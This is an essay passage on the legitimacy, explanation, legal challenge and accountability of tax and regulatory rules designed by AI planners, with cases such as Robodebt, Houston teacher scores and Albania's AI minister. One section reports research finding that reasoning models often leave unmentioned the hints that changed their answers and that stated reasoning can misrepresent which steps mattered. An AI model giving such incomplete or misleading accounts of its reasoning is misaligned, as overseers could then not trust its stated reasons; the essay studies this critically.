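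Limiting the AI to simple rules can also be unfair. In *Simplicity Creates Inequity*, Kleinberg and Mullainathan (2018) study rules that rank applicants for a limited number of places. A simple rule in their model ignores some information and gives the same score to everyone who looks alike on the rest. They prove that if one group is disadvantaged and a simple rule gives the same score to people with different qualifications, some more complex rule will raise both the average quality of those admitted (efficiency) and the disadvantaged group's share of the places (equity).

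Suppose a government has eight business grants for 20 applicants, 10 from a rich district and 10 from a poor one. Six applicants from the rich district have strong plans, but only two from the poor district do. Reading the plans takes time, so the government considers a lottery.

| Rule | Grants that go to strong plans | Grants that go to the poor district |
|---|---|---|
| Lottery | 40% | 50% |
| Strong plans from the poor district first, then a lottery | 50% | 58% |
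| Rich district first, then the poor district | 60% | 0% |
| Strong plans first | 100% | 25% |

The second rule beats the lottery on both counts. The third shows another of Kleinberg and Mullainathan's results, that simplification creates a reason to discriminate. An official who can't see the plans can fund more strong ones by favoring the rich district. Reading the plans would remove any reason to consider where an applicant lives. Kleinberg and Mullainathan point to a similar effect in hiring, where racial gaps in callbacks grew when some American localities stopped employers from asking about criminal records.

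The theorem doesn't show that the most accurate rule is the fairest. In the example, ranking everyone by the strength of their plans halves the poor district's share. The rule that improves on the lottery in both respects treats equally strong applicants differently depending on where they live. The law might forbid such a rule if the groups were defined by race or sex. The theorem also covers only one kind of simplicity, in a setting with a fixed number of places, so it applies more directly to grants and training courses than to income tax, which has no places to ration.

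The Swiss data provide some support. The connection between people's courses and their gender and nationality, measured from 0 (none) to 1 (complete), was 0.10 under the complex program and 0.27 under the decision tree. The tree used neither characteristic, but age, earnings and qualifications served as proxies for them. Bearth and colleagues reduced the figure to 0.08 almost without reducing employment, but the new tree had different cutoffs for Swiss men, Swiss women, foreign men and foreign women, and people exactly at a cutoff were sometimes assigned by lottery. Such a rule is still readable, but a minister might find it hard to defend. The simplest rule, a computer course for everyone, had no connection with gender or nationality.

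### What a readable rule can hide

A person can read a rule without learning why it is a good one. For example, Koster and colleagues chose the exponent of 22 in the common-pool formula by trying about 100 exponents on simulated players and keeping the one that produced the highest total. They could explain why the pool has to be nearly full before equal sharing begins, but no principle of fairness leads to 22 instead of 20.

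The readable program may also be only part of the rule. In the auction problem, one of the short programs appeared only to refuse bids below 0.5. A separate routine, which Liu and colleagues had written to keep bidders honest, then changed the price the winner paid, so the program earned more than an ordinary auction with that minimum bid. Someone who read only the program would have misunderstood the auction. The models also tended to use functions that are common in AI research but unfamiliar to most citizens, so even a ten-line program may take an expert to understand.

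Somebody also has to choose the rule class. Bearth and colleagues left out caseworkers' ratings of how employable each person was, because the ratings were subjective. That protected jobseekers from a caseworker's prejudice, but it also kept the trees from using what a caseworker had learned in an interview. Trott and colleagues mention limiting how often or how sharply a policy may change, which would prevent a planner from doubling a tax rate overnight. Each of these limits favors some people over others, so the choice belongs with the legislature more than with the engineers.

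A finance ministry could help by running the planner on several classes of rules and publishing how far each class's score falls below an unrestricted planner's, under more than one objective and in more than one simulator. The unrestricted planner is useful even if nobody intends to enact its rule, because without its score legislators can't tell whether a simple tax schedule gives up a day's work per person or a month's.

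## Explaining a learned rule to the people it binds

Suppose a parliament enacts a tax schedule shaped like the AI Economist's. It takes 43 percent of income between £39,000 and £160,000, but only 20 percent of income between £160,000 and £510,000. A nurse who earns £50,000 can read the schedule to learn what the rule is. If she asks why it treats her as it does, the answer is that £11,000 of her income falls in the 43 percent bracket, so she pays £4,730 on that part and would pay £430 less if she earned £1,000 less.

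Neither answer explains to her why parliament adopted this schedule rather than another. She gives up 43 pence of her next pound, while a surgeon on £200,000 gives up 20 pence. Simpler wording would not explain the difference, nor would a legal right to an explanation of her own tax bill.

The finance ministry could reply that the schedule scored highest in its simulator, which may be true but doesn't explain how a lower rate for surgeons raises the score. Zheng and colleagues had no intuitive explanation of their schedules either. Some of their simulations placed ten workers in a world divided by water, with more resources on one side. When the two most skilled workers lived on the richer side, a planner maximizing equality times productivity taxed incomes between 204 and 510 coins at lower rates than incomes below 84. When those two workers lived on the poorer side, it taxed the higher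 incomes at higher rates. Zheng and colleagues regard such differences as evidence that the planner adapts well, but a taxpayer would want to know which conditions it was adapting to.

### Why public power owes public reasons

An accurate explanation can still fail to justify a decision. Binns (2017), in *Algorithmic Accountability and Public Reason*, gives the example of a bank that turns down a loan application and explains that its scoring system has predicted well in the past. This will not satisfy an applicant who distrusts machine learning. Accountability becomes a formality if the bank's standards always prevail, but if the applicant's always do, one person can reject even the most careful system.

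Binns's solution is public reason, the idea that people with power must justify how they use it by principles that all reasonable citizens could accept, whatever their religion or moral outlook. "Lower tax rates on surgeons raise the incomes of the poorest" is such a justification, if it is true. Saying that a neural network produced the rule doesn't appeal to any such principle, and Binns suggests that a decision-maker who can say nothing more may fail the test by default.

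Public reason is better at excluding bad justifications than at choosing between good ones. Reasonable people can disagree about whether the inequality aversion parameter should be 1.2 or 1.4, and shared principles won't settle it. But Binns also argues that a system's goal sometimes matters more than how it reaches a result, and a ministry can always state the goal it gave its planner.

Lazar (2022), in *Legitimacy, Authority, and Democratic Duties of Explanation*, argues that governments owe explanations mainly to the political community, and only secondarily to the person affected. Suppose a town picks 100 litter constables at random, using a secret system that keeps no record. None of them can prove they have the right to give orders. For Lazar, the attempt to give them authority has failed, because authority depends partly on people being able to check it.

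An explanation of a learned rule is adequate if a reasonably competent citizen could use it to determine that officials have a right to their power and are using it properly. Citizens need to know which rules the system applies, what data it learned from, who made each decision and who authorized them to make it. They don't need to trace a neural network's calculations, but they do need to know whether engineers chose arbitrarily among several models that performed about equally well. If one training run of a tax planner recommended a tax rate of 43 percent and another recommended 40 percent with almost the same score, the ministry should say so.

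Many patients would prefer a drug that works for unknown reasons to a weaker one that doctors understand, and one could argue that taxpayers should accept an unexplained tax schedule on the same grounds. Lazar replies that researchers can test drugs in randomized trials, and that doctors and patients usually want the same result. A government can't run a trial of whole tax systems, and taxpayers such as the nurse and the surgeon have opposing interests in the schedule. The reply is convincing for taxation, but by the same reasoning, explanations would seem to matter less if the evidence were as good as it is in medicine.

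Lazar thinks they would still matter. Someone who follows a horoscope and happens to prosper is less self-determining than someone who makes the same choices and understands them, and Lazar applies the same idea to communities. The comparison is a little unfair, because a planner's search, unlike a horoscope, has some connection to results. But people also need to be able to see that the law treats them as equals, a requirement that Thomas Christiano's theory of democracy emphasizes. Without an explanation, the nurse can't tell the schedule apart from one written by a surgeons' lobby, even if it does benefit her.

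### Whether human laws meet this standard

Ordinary tax laws may not have a single rationale either. A 43 percent rate, for example, may be a compromise between one party that wanted 46 percent and another that wanted 40. *Inside Congress's Mind* (Manning, 2015) shows that rival schools of legal interpretation largely agree that Congress has no collective intention on the hard questions that reach the courts. Some voting theorists go further and argue that a statute may serve no coherent purpose, because majority preferences can cycle.

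Bell (1999), in *Legislative History Without Legislative Intent*, rejects the voting theorists' conclusion because legislators can change their minds during hearings and debates, and because real legislatures have not fallen into the endless cycles the theory predicts. Bell also argues that a legislature has a duty to explain its laws even when its members had different motives.

In Bell's example, a city council bans motor vehicles from a park after cars and motorcycles hit pedestrians there. Some supporters hope the ban will remove a war memorial made from a jeep, and others want to stop pollution from motor boats. But the committee's report presents the ban as a solution to road accidents. Bell thinks a court should rely on that public reason and allow both the jeep and the boats, whatever members privately wanted.

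A parliament could likewise publish an official reason for a planner's tax schedule and vote on the two together. Because the reason would be parliament's own, it would not have to describe what happened inside the neural network, but it would have to be true of the schedule. This is harder to check than the reason for banning cars from the park. Anyone can see how the ban prevents car accidents, but whether a low tax rate for surgeons helps nurses depends on how the economy works.

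Political bargains also leave evidence of who wanted what. If legislators gave surgeons a low rate to win one party's votes, the nurse still has no good reason to accept it, but she knows whom to vote against. A planner's schedule leaves no such evidence unless officials record how they chose the objective and the simulator. The counter-case shows that no law should be expected to have a single rationale, but a government that uses a planner still has to give a public reason for the result.

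### What technical methods can supply

Feature attribution divides a system's output among its inputs. Suppose a planner raises the middle tax rate from 30 to 43 percent in a year when both inequality and the price of wood are high. High inequality alone would have raised the rate to 34 percent, and high prices alone would have left it at 30. A common method, based on Shapley values, averages each input's effect over every order in which the inputs could be added:

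inequality = (4 + 13)/2 = 8.5 points

wood price = (0 + 9)/2 = 4.5 points

The figures correctly add up to 13 points, but a reader could wrongly conclude that high wood prices raise taxes on their own. Attribution also describes only how the planner reacts to its inputs and gives no reason to adopt a planner that reacts this way.

A counterfactual explanation shows what would have happened if something had been different. Lazar recommends changing a characteristic that should be irrelevant, such as race, to check whether a system treats like cases alike, but warns that other data can reveal a person's race even then. Researchers can also apply counterfactuals to a whole rule by changing one tax rate and rerunning the simulation. Zheng and colleagues found a link between the top earner's tax rate and the poorest workers' incomes, which is the kind of reason the nurse is looking for, but it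 is only as reliable as their simulation of a four-worker economy.

Comparing the chosen rule with rejected ones comes closest to explaining why a government adopted it. Zheng and colleagues found that 46 percent more wealth passed from the most skilled worker to the others under their planner's schedule than under the alternatives, and that the least skilled workers earned 9 percent more from trading. Citizens can see from these figures what they would gain from the schedule, but a ministry can make almost any schedule look good by comparing it with weak alternatives.

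The nurse needs to see how the schedule compares with the best one under which surgeons pay at least her rate. A ministry could find that schedule by running the planner again with the restriction. If the original schedule scores 100 and the restricted one 99.8, the ministry has hardly any reason to tax her next pound more heavily than a surgeon's. If the restricted schedule scores 90, it has a much better reason, as long as the gap also appears in other simulators.

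Officials have to save the rejected schedules and their scores so that such comparisons are available later. Schmitz and Bryson (2025) argue in *A Moral Agency Framework for Legitimate Integration of AI in Bureaucracies* that AI does not inevitably make public bodies opaque. Digital systems can make an organization easier to inspect, but only if someone designs them to keep the necessary records.

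### Reasons written by language models

A planner built on a language model can write a fluent defense of every tax rate it proposes. *Counterfactual Simulation Training for Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness* (2026) describes two ways a model's written reasoning can be unfaithful. It can include reasons that were not part of the model's actual reasoning, or omit something that was important in reaching the answer.

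Reasoning models often don't acknowledge information that changed their answers. In *Lie to Me*, Young (2026) gave 12 openly available reasoning models 498 multiple-choice questions with added hints, such as an answer suggested by someone else. When a hint changed a model's answer, the model's reasoning acknowledged the hint between 39.7 and 89.9 percent of the time, depending on the model. An earlier evaluation found rates of 25 percent for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1.

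These percentages are approximate, because different ways of classifying the same responses gave results up to 12.9 points apart. The models are also no longer the newest, but the wide range among them suggests that a ministry would have to test the particular model it planned to use. A lobbyist's submission in the planner's instructions could act much like one of Young's hints, changing a tax rate without appearing among the stated reasons.

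Young also searched the responses for keywords that acknowledged the hint. The keywords appeared in about 87.5 percent of the working text that models produce before answering, but in only 28.6 percent of the answers. A government that published only the final explanation could therefore leave out the text most likely to reveal what influenced the model.

Even a model's full written reasoning can mislead readers about which steps mattered. Du, Hoyle and colleagues (2026), in *Legibility is Not Interpretability*, had small language models solve mathematics problems, then restarted each solution 50 times from every step to see how often it reached the same final answer. In one solution, two steps suggested there might be a mistake and looked equally important on the page. The first had no effect on the chance of reaching the final answer, while the second raised it from about 52 to 94 percent.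 Other language models were far less accurate at picking out the steps that mattered than the data would have allowed. Legislators reading a long argument for a tax schedule would probably also struggle to tell which steps mattered.

A language model's stated reason for a rule can be sound even if it played no part in producing the rule. If the stated reason for the 43 percent rate is that few nurses will work less, economists can test that prediction. Stated reasons are much less useful for ruling out hidden influences, such as a bias toward the company that supplied the model. To look for those, officials would have to change the suspected influence and see whether the rate changes.

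### Separate models for separate groups

In *AI-Mediated Explainable Regulation for Justice*, Hofweber, Sudmann and Pournaras (2026) propose a system for recommending the detailed regulations that agencies write to implement laws, often out of public view. The system is designed so that people can see the reason for its recommendation. They reject asking a single language model to decide, because nobody could tell whether its stated reasons had produced the decision or were only given afterwards to justify it.

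One proposed system would have a separate AI model for each group with a stake in the decision. Each model would learn its group's preferences from what members report, perhaps through a phone app. A published aggregation rule would then combine the preferences into a recommendation. The reason for a regulation would consist of the groups' preferences, the relevant facts and the aggregation rule, and citizens could inspect all three.

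They illustrate this with a government that could put five polluting power plants all in one neighborhood or one in each of five neighborhoods, each with 100 residents. One nearby plant causes each resident one day of illness a year, and five together cause ten days. If everyone has one vote, putting all the plants in one neighborhood wins by 400 to 100. If each vote counts in proportion to the days of illness at stake for the voter, spreading them out wins by 900 to 400, because residents of the unlucky neighborhood would each avoid nine days and everyone else would accept one. The government can then say openly that it spread the plants out because it gave more weight to people who stood to suffer more.

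The example also shows how much the explanation depends on the facts. If five plants caused five days of illness instead of ten, the weighted vote would be a 400–400 tie. Hofweber and colleagues see this as an advantage because the system could flag a regulation for review whenever the evidence or society's values changed.

Hofweber and colleagues acknowledge that no such system exists yet. Building one would not remove every source of opacity. Officials would still have to decide which groups get a model and to justify the aggregation rule. If the group models were large language models, citizens would also need evidence that each one represented its group accurately.

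The AI Economist's tax schedules are hard to explain even though its objective is an explicit aggregation rule. The power-plant example has two options, which anyone can compare, while seven tax brackets with 21 possible rates each allow about 1.8 billion schedules. A published rule can show why one schedule beat a particular rival, but citizens can't check every alternative for themselves.

Hofweber and colleagues want regulators to keep the final decision, and suggest that a regulator who departs from the system's recommendation could have to justify this publicly. A government that adopted the idea should also require a public justification from regulators who follow the recommendation. Otherwise, officials could avoid explaining themselves by always agreeing with the system.

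## Challenging a rule and finding who answers for it

Suppose the nurse reads the ministry's reasons for taxing her next pound at 43 percent and still thinks the rate is wrong. Where she can complain depends on which part of the process she blames.

| What she challenges | Example of a complaint | Main forum |
|---|---|---|
| The objective | The formula puts too little weight on people with her income | The legislature |
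| The simulator | It wrongly assumes that surgeons would work far less at a higher rate | Expert review, for example by an audit office |
| The rule | It taxes a surgeon's next pound less than hers for no good reason | The legislature, or a court if the rule breaks a higher law |
| One application of the rule | The tax office counted her overtime twice | A tax tribunal or other appeal body |

The law helps her most with her overtime complaint, because a tribunal has to hear it, while a legislator or an auditor can ignore her letter.

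### Rights against individual decisions

European law on automated decisions also focuses on individual cases. Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision affects them legally or in a similarly serious way. Exceptions can be based on a contract, explicit consent or a law with suitable safeguards. In the first two cases, the person can still ask for a human to step in and can contest the decision.

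The EU's Court of Justice has interpreted these rights broadly. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, sells banks scores that predict whether people will repay their loans. It argued that the banks made the decisions and it only supplied a number. In 2023 the court held (case C-634/21) that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it. Otherwise, a rejected applicant could get no explanation from either SCHUFA or the bank, because the bank would not know how SCHUFA had calculated the score.

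In *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (C-203/22, 2025), a mobile phone company refused a customer a contract costing €10 a month after an automated credit check. The court ruled that the customer was entitled to a clear explanation of how the system had used their data, and that a complicated formula would not be enough. A company that wants to protect a trade secret has to show the disputed information to a court or regulator, which decides how much the customer may see.

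Article 86 of the EU's AI Act gives people a right to an explanation when a decision made using a high-risk AI system seriously affects them. The Act's list of high-risk uses includes deciding who qualifies for public benefits, but not designing tax rates. Article 86 was due to apply from August 2026, but an amendment that July postponed the rules for the listed uses to December 2, 2027. The right will therefore probably have little practical effect before then.

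None of these rights would get the nurse a different tax schedule, because a human official rechecking her bill would apply the same rates. She might argue by analogy with SCHUFA that the planner made the real decision and parliament only copied it. But the SCHUFA ruling concerned a score calculated for an identified person from that person's data, whereas a tax schedule applies to everybody.

### Challenging a general rule

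If a legislature itself enacts the planner's schedule, courts can do little to overturn it. British courts cannot strike down an Act of Parliament. American courts uphold most tax laws if they can think of any rational reason for them, even one that legislators never considered.

An American agency that makes rules under powers delegated by Congress has to meet a higher standard. The Harvard Environmental and Energy Law Program's *Notice and Comment in the Trump Administration* (2026) describes the notice-and-comment procedure, in which the agency publishes a proposed rule, invites public comments, and has to respond to the significant ones when it issues the final rule. A court can overturn the rule as "arbitrary and capricious" if the agency ignored an important issue or failed to connect its evidence to its decision.

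This procedure lets people challenge a simulator. Skerry (2026) writes in *Don't Believe the Hype*, a memo for the advocacy group Public Citizen, that agencies must disclose the technical studies, data and computer models behind a rule. In a 1983 case about leaded gasoline, the federal appeals court in Washington said that an agency must explain its model's assumptions and defend them if challenged. A group representing home carers could therefore object that the simulated economy leaves carers out, and the agency would have to respond.

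The planner's choice of one schedule over the others is harder to challenge. In *Do Large Language Models Dream of the Administrative Procedure Act?*, Jones and Ünel expect that a court will seldom examine how an agency used AI if the final rule's stated reasons are coherent, fit the evidence and answer the main comments. If an agency gives the sensible reason that a 43 percent rate balances revenue against the incentive to work, a court might uphold the rate without learning that a schedule with equal rates for nurses and surgeons scored almost as well.

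Lauren McFerran of the AFL-CIO Tech Institute, a labor organization, expects courts to be more suspicious. In Government Executive's *AI's growing role in rulemaking raises new transparency questions* (2026), she says that judges look for a rational connection between evidence, reasoning and decision, and may not find one in a system whose steps nobody can follow. Which prediction is right probably depends on how the agency justifies the rate. If it cites the planner's score, it has to defend the planner, which may never come up if the agency gives ordinary economic reasons instead.

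Jones and Ünel suggest that the AI propose three standards, with the advantages and disadvantages of each, and that officials choose one and explain why. This would put the agency on firmer legal ground. They also want agencies to invite comments on their choice of AI system. A legislature could go further and require an agency to publish the planner's objective and its best rejected schedules along with the proposed rule.

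Optimization also makes it harder for an agency to act on public comments. American courts require a final rule to be a "logical outgrowth" of the proposed one, so that people have a fair chance to comment on what the agency adopts. If the carers' objection succeeds and the agency reruns the planner with carers included, all seven tax rates may change, and the agency may have to start the procedure again. This gives it a reason to defend a flawed simulator instead of correcting it.

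### Robodebt, Houston and Boston

The best evidence on how challenges to a planner's rule might go comes from disputes about other automated systems.

Australia's Robodebt scheme, which began in 2015 and used no AI, compared the income that people on benefits had reported every two weeks with their annual income in tax records. If the two did not match and the person could not explain why, the system divided the annual figure by 26 and assumed they had earned that amount every two weeks. Someone who earned A$26,000 in the first half of the year, then claimed benefits for six months with no income, would appear to have earned A$1,000 every two weeks while on benefits. The government would then demand money back.

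Australia's Federal Court said in a 2021 judgment that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people. The government had collected about A$751 million of this.

People could appeal against their own debts, and some won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the appeals tribunal, ruled that averaging did not prove that a debt existed. But the tribunal did not publish decisions at that level, and each decision settled only that case. The department did not appeal to a higher body, which might have ruled against the whole method in public. It kept using averaging until November 2019, when it conceded a test case in the Federal Court.

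In 2023 a Royal Commission, a public inquiry that can compel people to give evidence, described Robodebt as "a crude and cruel mechanism, neither fair nor legal", and found that government lawyers had warned in 2014 that averaging did not fit the law. It also found that Scott Morrison, the minister who took the proposal to cabinet and later became prime minister, had allowed cabinet to be misled, which Morrison denies. In 2024 the public service's regulator found that 12 current and former officials had broken its code of conduct, but it could not penalize those who had already left. Taxpayers covered the refunds and compensation, including a further A$475 million that the government agreed to pay in 2025.

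Robodebt's victims had a right to appeal but no quick way to stop the rule. Teachers in Houston could not even check the numbers they wanted to contest. The city's school district judged them partly by "value-added" scores, which estimate how much each teacher has improved students' test results. A private company, SAS, calculated the scores with software it kept secret. The district aimed to keep no more than 15 percent of the teachers whose scores it rated ineffective.

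The teachers' union and several teachers sued. In 2017 a federal judge let them go to trial on their claim that teachers who could not verify their scores had no fair chance to contest a dismissal. The judge rejected their claim that the scores were too poor a measure to use at all, because the Constitution requires only a rational connection between a policy and its goal, and a crude measure can meet that test. The teachers could challenge how the district applied the scores to them much more easily than they could challenge the method.

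The district settled, agreeing not to dismiss teachers on the basis of scores they could not verify, and paid $237,000 toward the union's legal costs. SAS kept its algorithm secret. The judge had noted that a court can overturn a policy based on a secret algorithm without forcing the company to reveal it, so the district had to answer for a calculation that it, like the teachers, could not fully inspect.

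The district had also told teachers that correcting one score would mean rerunning the analysis for everyone, which might change other teachers' scores. An AI planner creates the same difficulty because its tax rates all depend on one another. A tribunal can correct one person's tax bill without affecting anyone else's, but it can't correct one tax rate and assume that the others are still best.

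Boston comes closest to having a planner, because a program searched for the rule itself. The city's public schools asked researchers at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology to find start times that would let teenagers sleep later, send young children home earlier and save money on buses. In December 2017 the School Committee, whose members the mayor appoints, unanimously approved the policy. The district then published each school's start time.

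The plan would have changed the hours of about 84 percent of schools. The share of high school students who started after 8 a.m. would have risen from 27 to 94 percent, and the share of elementary school students who finished after 4 p.m. would have fallen from 33 to 15 percent. But some elementary schools would have started at 7:15 and sent children home in the early afternoon, while many parents were still at work. Parents protested at public meetings and signed petitions, and the superintendent withdrew the plan about two weeks after publishing it.

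The parents succeeded without a lawsuit because they knew what a 7:15 start would do to their day. Few taxpayers could tell as easily how seven new tax rates would affect them. The case also shows the danger of voting on an objective without previewing its results, since the committee had approved the goals before the public saw the start times they led to.

Protest favors people with the time and confidence to attend meetings. Kade Crockford of the American Civil Liberties Union of Massachusetts and Joi Ito, then at MIT, defended the algorithm in the Boston Globe, arguing that it had done what officials asked. They pointed out that white students were more likely than others to have convenient start times under the existing schedule, and that the new plan would have shared those times more evenly. Withdrawing the plan spared the parents who objected to the changes but left the unequal schedule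 in place.

### Governments that use AI to make rules

Governments have begun to use AI in rule-making, mostly to draft text and sort comments. These systems raise a similar question about whether officials still make the decision, although they don't search for the best rule under a stated objective.

In January 2026 ProPublica reported that the US Department of Transportation planned to write regulations with Google's Gemini model. At a demonstration for staff, a presenter said Gemini could do 80 to 90 percent of the work. The document it produced there looked like a proposed rule but, one staff member recalled, seemed to lack the actual text of the regulation. The department's general counsel, Gregory Zerzan, said a draft should take no more than 20 minutes, and he wanted rules ready for White House review within 30 days of the initial idea. "We want good enough," he told colleagues. The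 department had already used AI to draft an aviation rule, which was still unpublished.

Jordan Ascher, a lawyer at the policy group Governing for Impact, argues in *Some First Principles on Large Language Model Capabilities and Federal Rulemaking* (2026) that an agency should use a model only where its staff can check the output, and should have it write no more than they can check. For example, a lawyer can confirm that a rule fits one court decision but would struggle to confirm a model's conclusion that it fits all of them. The Transportation Department's plan looks reckless by that standard. The department had lost nearly 4,000 of its 57,000 employees in a year, including more than 100 lawyers, so fewer people would have been checking far more text.

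The Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), which President Trump set up to cut spending and regulation, proposed using AI to help eliminate half of all federal regulations. A DOGE associate developed a tool for this, SweetREX, and pitched it to the housing department, but Public Citizen says it is unclear whether anyone used it. According to Ascher, the Treasury has reported a tool that identifies regulations to repeal and drafts the documents.

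AI also affects how people object to rules through public comments. SEJ's *AI Push in Rulemaking Adds New Legal Risks for Federal Agencies* reports that the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention uses AI to analyze comments. A student advocacy group sued the Education Department in October 2025 to find out how much it had relied on AI in rule-making, after the department appeared to have used AI to answer comments. People can hardly object that their comments were misread if they don't know AI was used to analyze them. Objectors use AI too. Skerry reports that the air pollution authority in Southern California rejected a plan to phase out gas appliances after receiving more than 20,000 AI-generated comments against it.

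In April 2025 the United Arab Emirates' cabinet approved a Regulatory Intelligence Office to help draft laws and review existing ones with AI, which the government said could make lawmaking up to 70 percent faster. Two months later the prime minister announced that a national AI system would become an advisory member of the cabinet in January 2026. Only half the members of the country's Federal National Council are elected, and the council can advise on laws but cannot block them. Residents who object to an AI-drafted law therefore cannot turn to an elected legislature with the power to reject it.

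In September 2025 Albania's Prime Minister Edi Rama appointed Diella, an AI system, as minister overseeing public contracts. He promised that tenders would become "100 percent free from corruption", according to the Tirana Times' *Albania Turns to Artificial Intelligence Amid Deep Corruption Crisis* (2025). IntelliNews' *Agency behind Albania's AI minister faces corruption investigation* (2026) reports that in August 2026 the government had still not fully explained how Diella would oversee tenders.

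Prosecutors have accused senior officials at the state agency that built Diella of rigging other tenders in return for kickbacks. They have charged the agency's director and deputy director, but nobody had been indicted as of August. The investigation was still under way as Diella completed its first year in office, according to ABC Color's *Escándalo de corrupción salpica a Diella, la ministra creada con IA* (2026). A bidder who can't bribe a program can still bribe the people who write its criteria or enter its data. The actor sued the Council of Ministers to challenge the use of her face and voice, as the Tirana Times' *Albania's AI Minister Diella Sued by Actor Over Image Use* (2026) reports.

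### The responsibility gap

Suppose the 43 percent schedule raises £4 billion less than the ministry predicted, because surgeons move their income into companies, which the simulated workers could not do. Members of parliament can point out that they chose only the objective. The economists built the simulator they were asked for, the vendor's software found the highest-scoring schedule, and the official who recommended it followed the approved procedure. The political theorist Dennis Thompson called this the problem of many hands, in which so many people contribute to a decision that none of them seems responsible for the result.

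Machine learning may make it even harder to find who answers for a rule. Andreas Matthias argued in *The responsibility gap* (2004) that we can fairly hold people responsible for a machine only if they can predict and control what it does. The makers of a machine that learns cannot fully do either, so blaming them for some of its actions would be unjust, and the machine itself cannot take the blame.

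The argument is strongest as a claim about moral blame. Accountability in Bovens's sense requires less, because a minister can owe parliament an explanation for something she neither foresaw nor caused. The law can specify in advance who has to answer if something goes wrong, just as it makes employers pay for many of their employees' mistakes. Schmitz and Bryson similarly argue that what they call "ethics sinks", arrangements in which responsibility disappears between people and machines, result from decisions about how to design the technology and the institution. On this view, a ministry that can't say who answers for its planner has organized itself badly.

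An American court applied much the same principle in May 2026. The case began when two DOGE staff members gave ChatGPT descriptions of grants from the National Endowment for the Humanities, a federal agency. They asked whether each grant related "at all to DEI" (diversity, equity and inclusion) and told it to answer in less than 120 characters. The government then canceled more than 1,400 grants. One that ChatGPT had flagged was for a whaling museum that hoped to create an "inclusive" experience.

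The government suggested that ChatGPT was responsible for any discrimination. The court disagreed, because DOGE had chosen the tool, written the prompt and set the criterion. It held that ChatGPT's classifications "are the Government's own for constitutional purposes", as Ascher recounts in *A Judicial Wake-Up Call on Government by AI* (2026). A ministry that chose an AI planner and wrote its objective would probably be held responsible in the same way.

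The same ruling shows why putting an official's name on a decision isn't enough. Congress had given power over the grants to the agency's chair, Michael McDonald, whose name appeared on the termination letters. But DOGE had drawn up the list, overruled his objections and sent the letters. McDonald could not explain why some grants survived. The U.S. District Court for the Southern District of New York (2026) called his signature "a fig leaf" and held that the terminations had no legal effect.

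A named official needs the power to refuse a planner's recommendation and enough information to know when to refuse. *When "The Devil Made Me Do It" Is Not a Defense* (2026), an analysis by the law firm Sidley, reports that a court in a case involving ChatGPT noted that there was no example of a person who had reviewed one of its rationales, disagreed with it and acted differently. A parliamentary committee could ask a finance ministry for the same kind of evidence. If an official has approved 200 recommendations and rejected none, the planner may be excellent, but the committee would have good reason to ask how carefully she checked them.

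Naming an official can also produce a scapegoat. The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish uses the term "moral crumple zone", after the part of a car that absorbs the force of a crash, for a person who takes the blame for an automated system despite having little control over it. A junior official who had one afternoon to review a tax schedule would be in that position. Naming the minister would be fairer, because the minister can delay the schedule, pay for a second simulator or decide not to use a planner at all.

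The vendor should be accountable too. Voters can't remove a software company, and the nurse has no contract with it, but the ministry does and can use that contract to require access to the code, cooperation with courts and auditors, and payment for defects. Houston's school district could not show teachers how SAS had calculated their scores. To avoid a similar problem, a ministry should settle these terms before it buys a planner, while it can still choose another supplier.

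## Override, expiry and amendment

A ministry that buys an AI planner also has to decide who can suspend or change the planner's tax schedule. Firms invest less if a minister can suspend the tax rate at any moment, because they want to know the rate will last before they build a factory. But if nobody can suspend it, the rate will do harm when a war or a pandemic makes the economy unlike the one in the simulator.

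### When an override is worth its cost

Lohmann (2003), in *Why Do Institutions Matter*, restates a model she published in 1992, in which a government can overrule its central bank but pays a fixed political cost for doing so. The same idea applies to taxes. Suppose the planner sets a rate of 40 percent, and a shock moves the best rate x percentage points away from that. Keeping the 40 percent rate then costs the public £10 million times x². The minister can switch to the best rate, but would lose so much trust that only a public gain of more than £250 million makes it worthwhile. The minister therefore overrides the planner when

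10x² > 250

which means when the best rate is more than five points from 40. In a mild recession with a best rate of 37 percent, an override would gain £90 million, and the minister leaves the rule alone. In a banking crisis with a best rate of 32 percent, it would gain £640 million, and the minister acts. If overriding cost nothing, the minister would change the rate whenever it suited, and nobody could plan around it.

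In Lohmann's model, the government never has to use its override. A central banker facing an extreme shock concedes just enough that overruling her is not worthwhile. In the tax example, an official in charge of the rate would cut it to 37 percent during the banking crisis. That is still five points too high, but the minister would gain only £250 million by overruling the official and cutting it further. A rate fixed in statute can't be adjusted this way. A planner could learn to make such concessions if its simulator included a minister with the power to overrule it. Its rates would then partly reflect the minister's wishes, but there would be no order on record to show this.

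Obstfeld (1991), in *Destabilizing Effects of Exchange-Rate Escape Clauses*, argues that a government will use an escape clause properly only if misuse hurts the decision-maker personally, for example through a pay cut. Lohmann expects an audience to impose the penalty. Voters can remove a government, but they notice only simple events, such as the firing of a central banker, and struggle to tell a justified breach from an unjustified one. Specialists can tell the difference but have few votes. Germany's central bank regularly missed its yearly money-supply targets, explained why to the specialists who followed it, and kept its reputation. A finance ministry would likewise need people outside government who understood the simulator well enough to judge the ministry's excuses.

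### Override powers over central banks

Some countries have written an override into their central bank laws. Britain's dates from 1998, Canada's is in the *Bank of Canada Act* (1985), and New Zealand revised its override in the *Reserve Bank of New Zealand (Monetary Policy) Amendment Act 2018*.

| Country | Who can order it | What the order changes | Limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | The Treasury, in "extreme economic circumstances" | Monetary policy | Lapses after 28 sitting days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it, and after three months in any case |
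| Canada | The finance minister, with cabinet approval | Monetary policy | Must be specific, in writing and for a stated period, with immediate publication |
| New Zealand | The Governor-General, on the finance minister's advice | The central bank's economic objectives | Lasts up to 12 months |

New Zealand's order changes the central bank's goal and leaves the bank to pursue it, while the other two let the government set policy itself. A legislature could give a minister either power over an AI planner. Changing the planner's goal would alter every tax rate, so a minister worried about one rate would do less damage by suspending only that rate.

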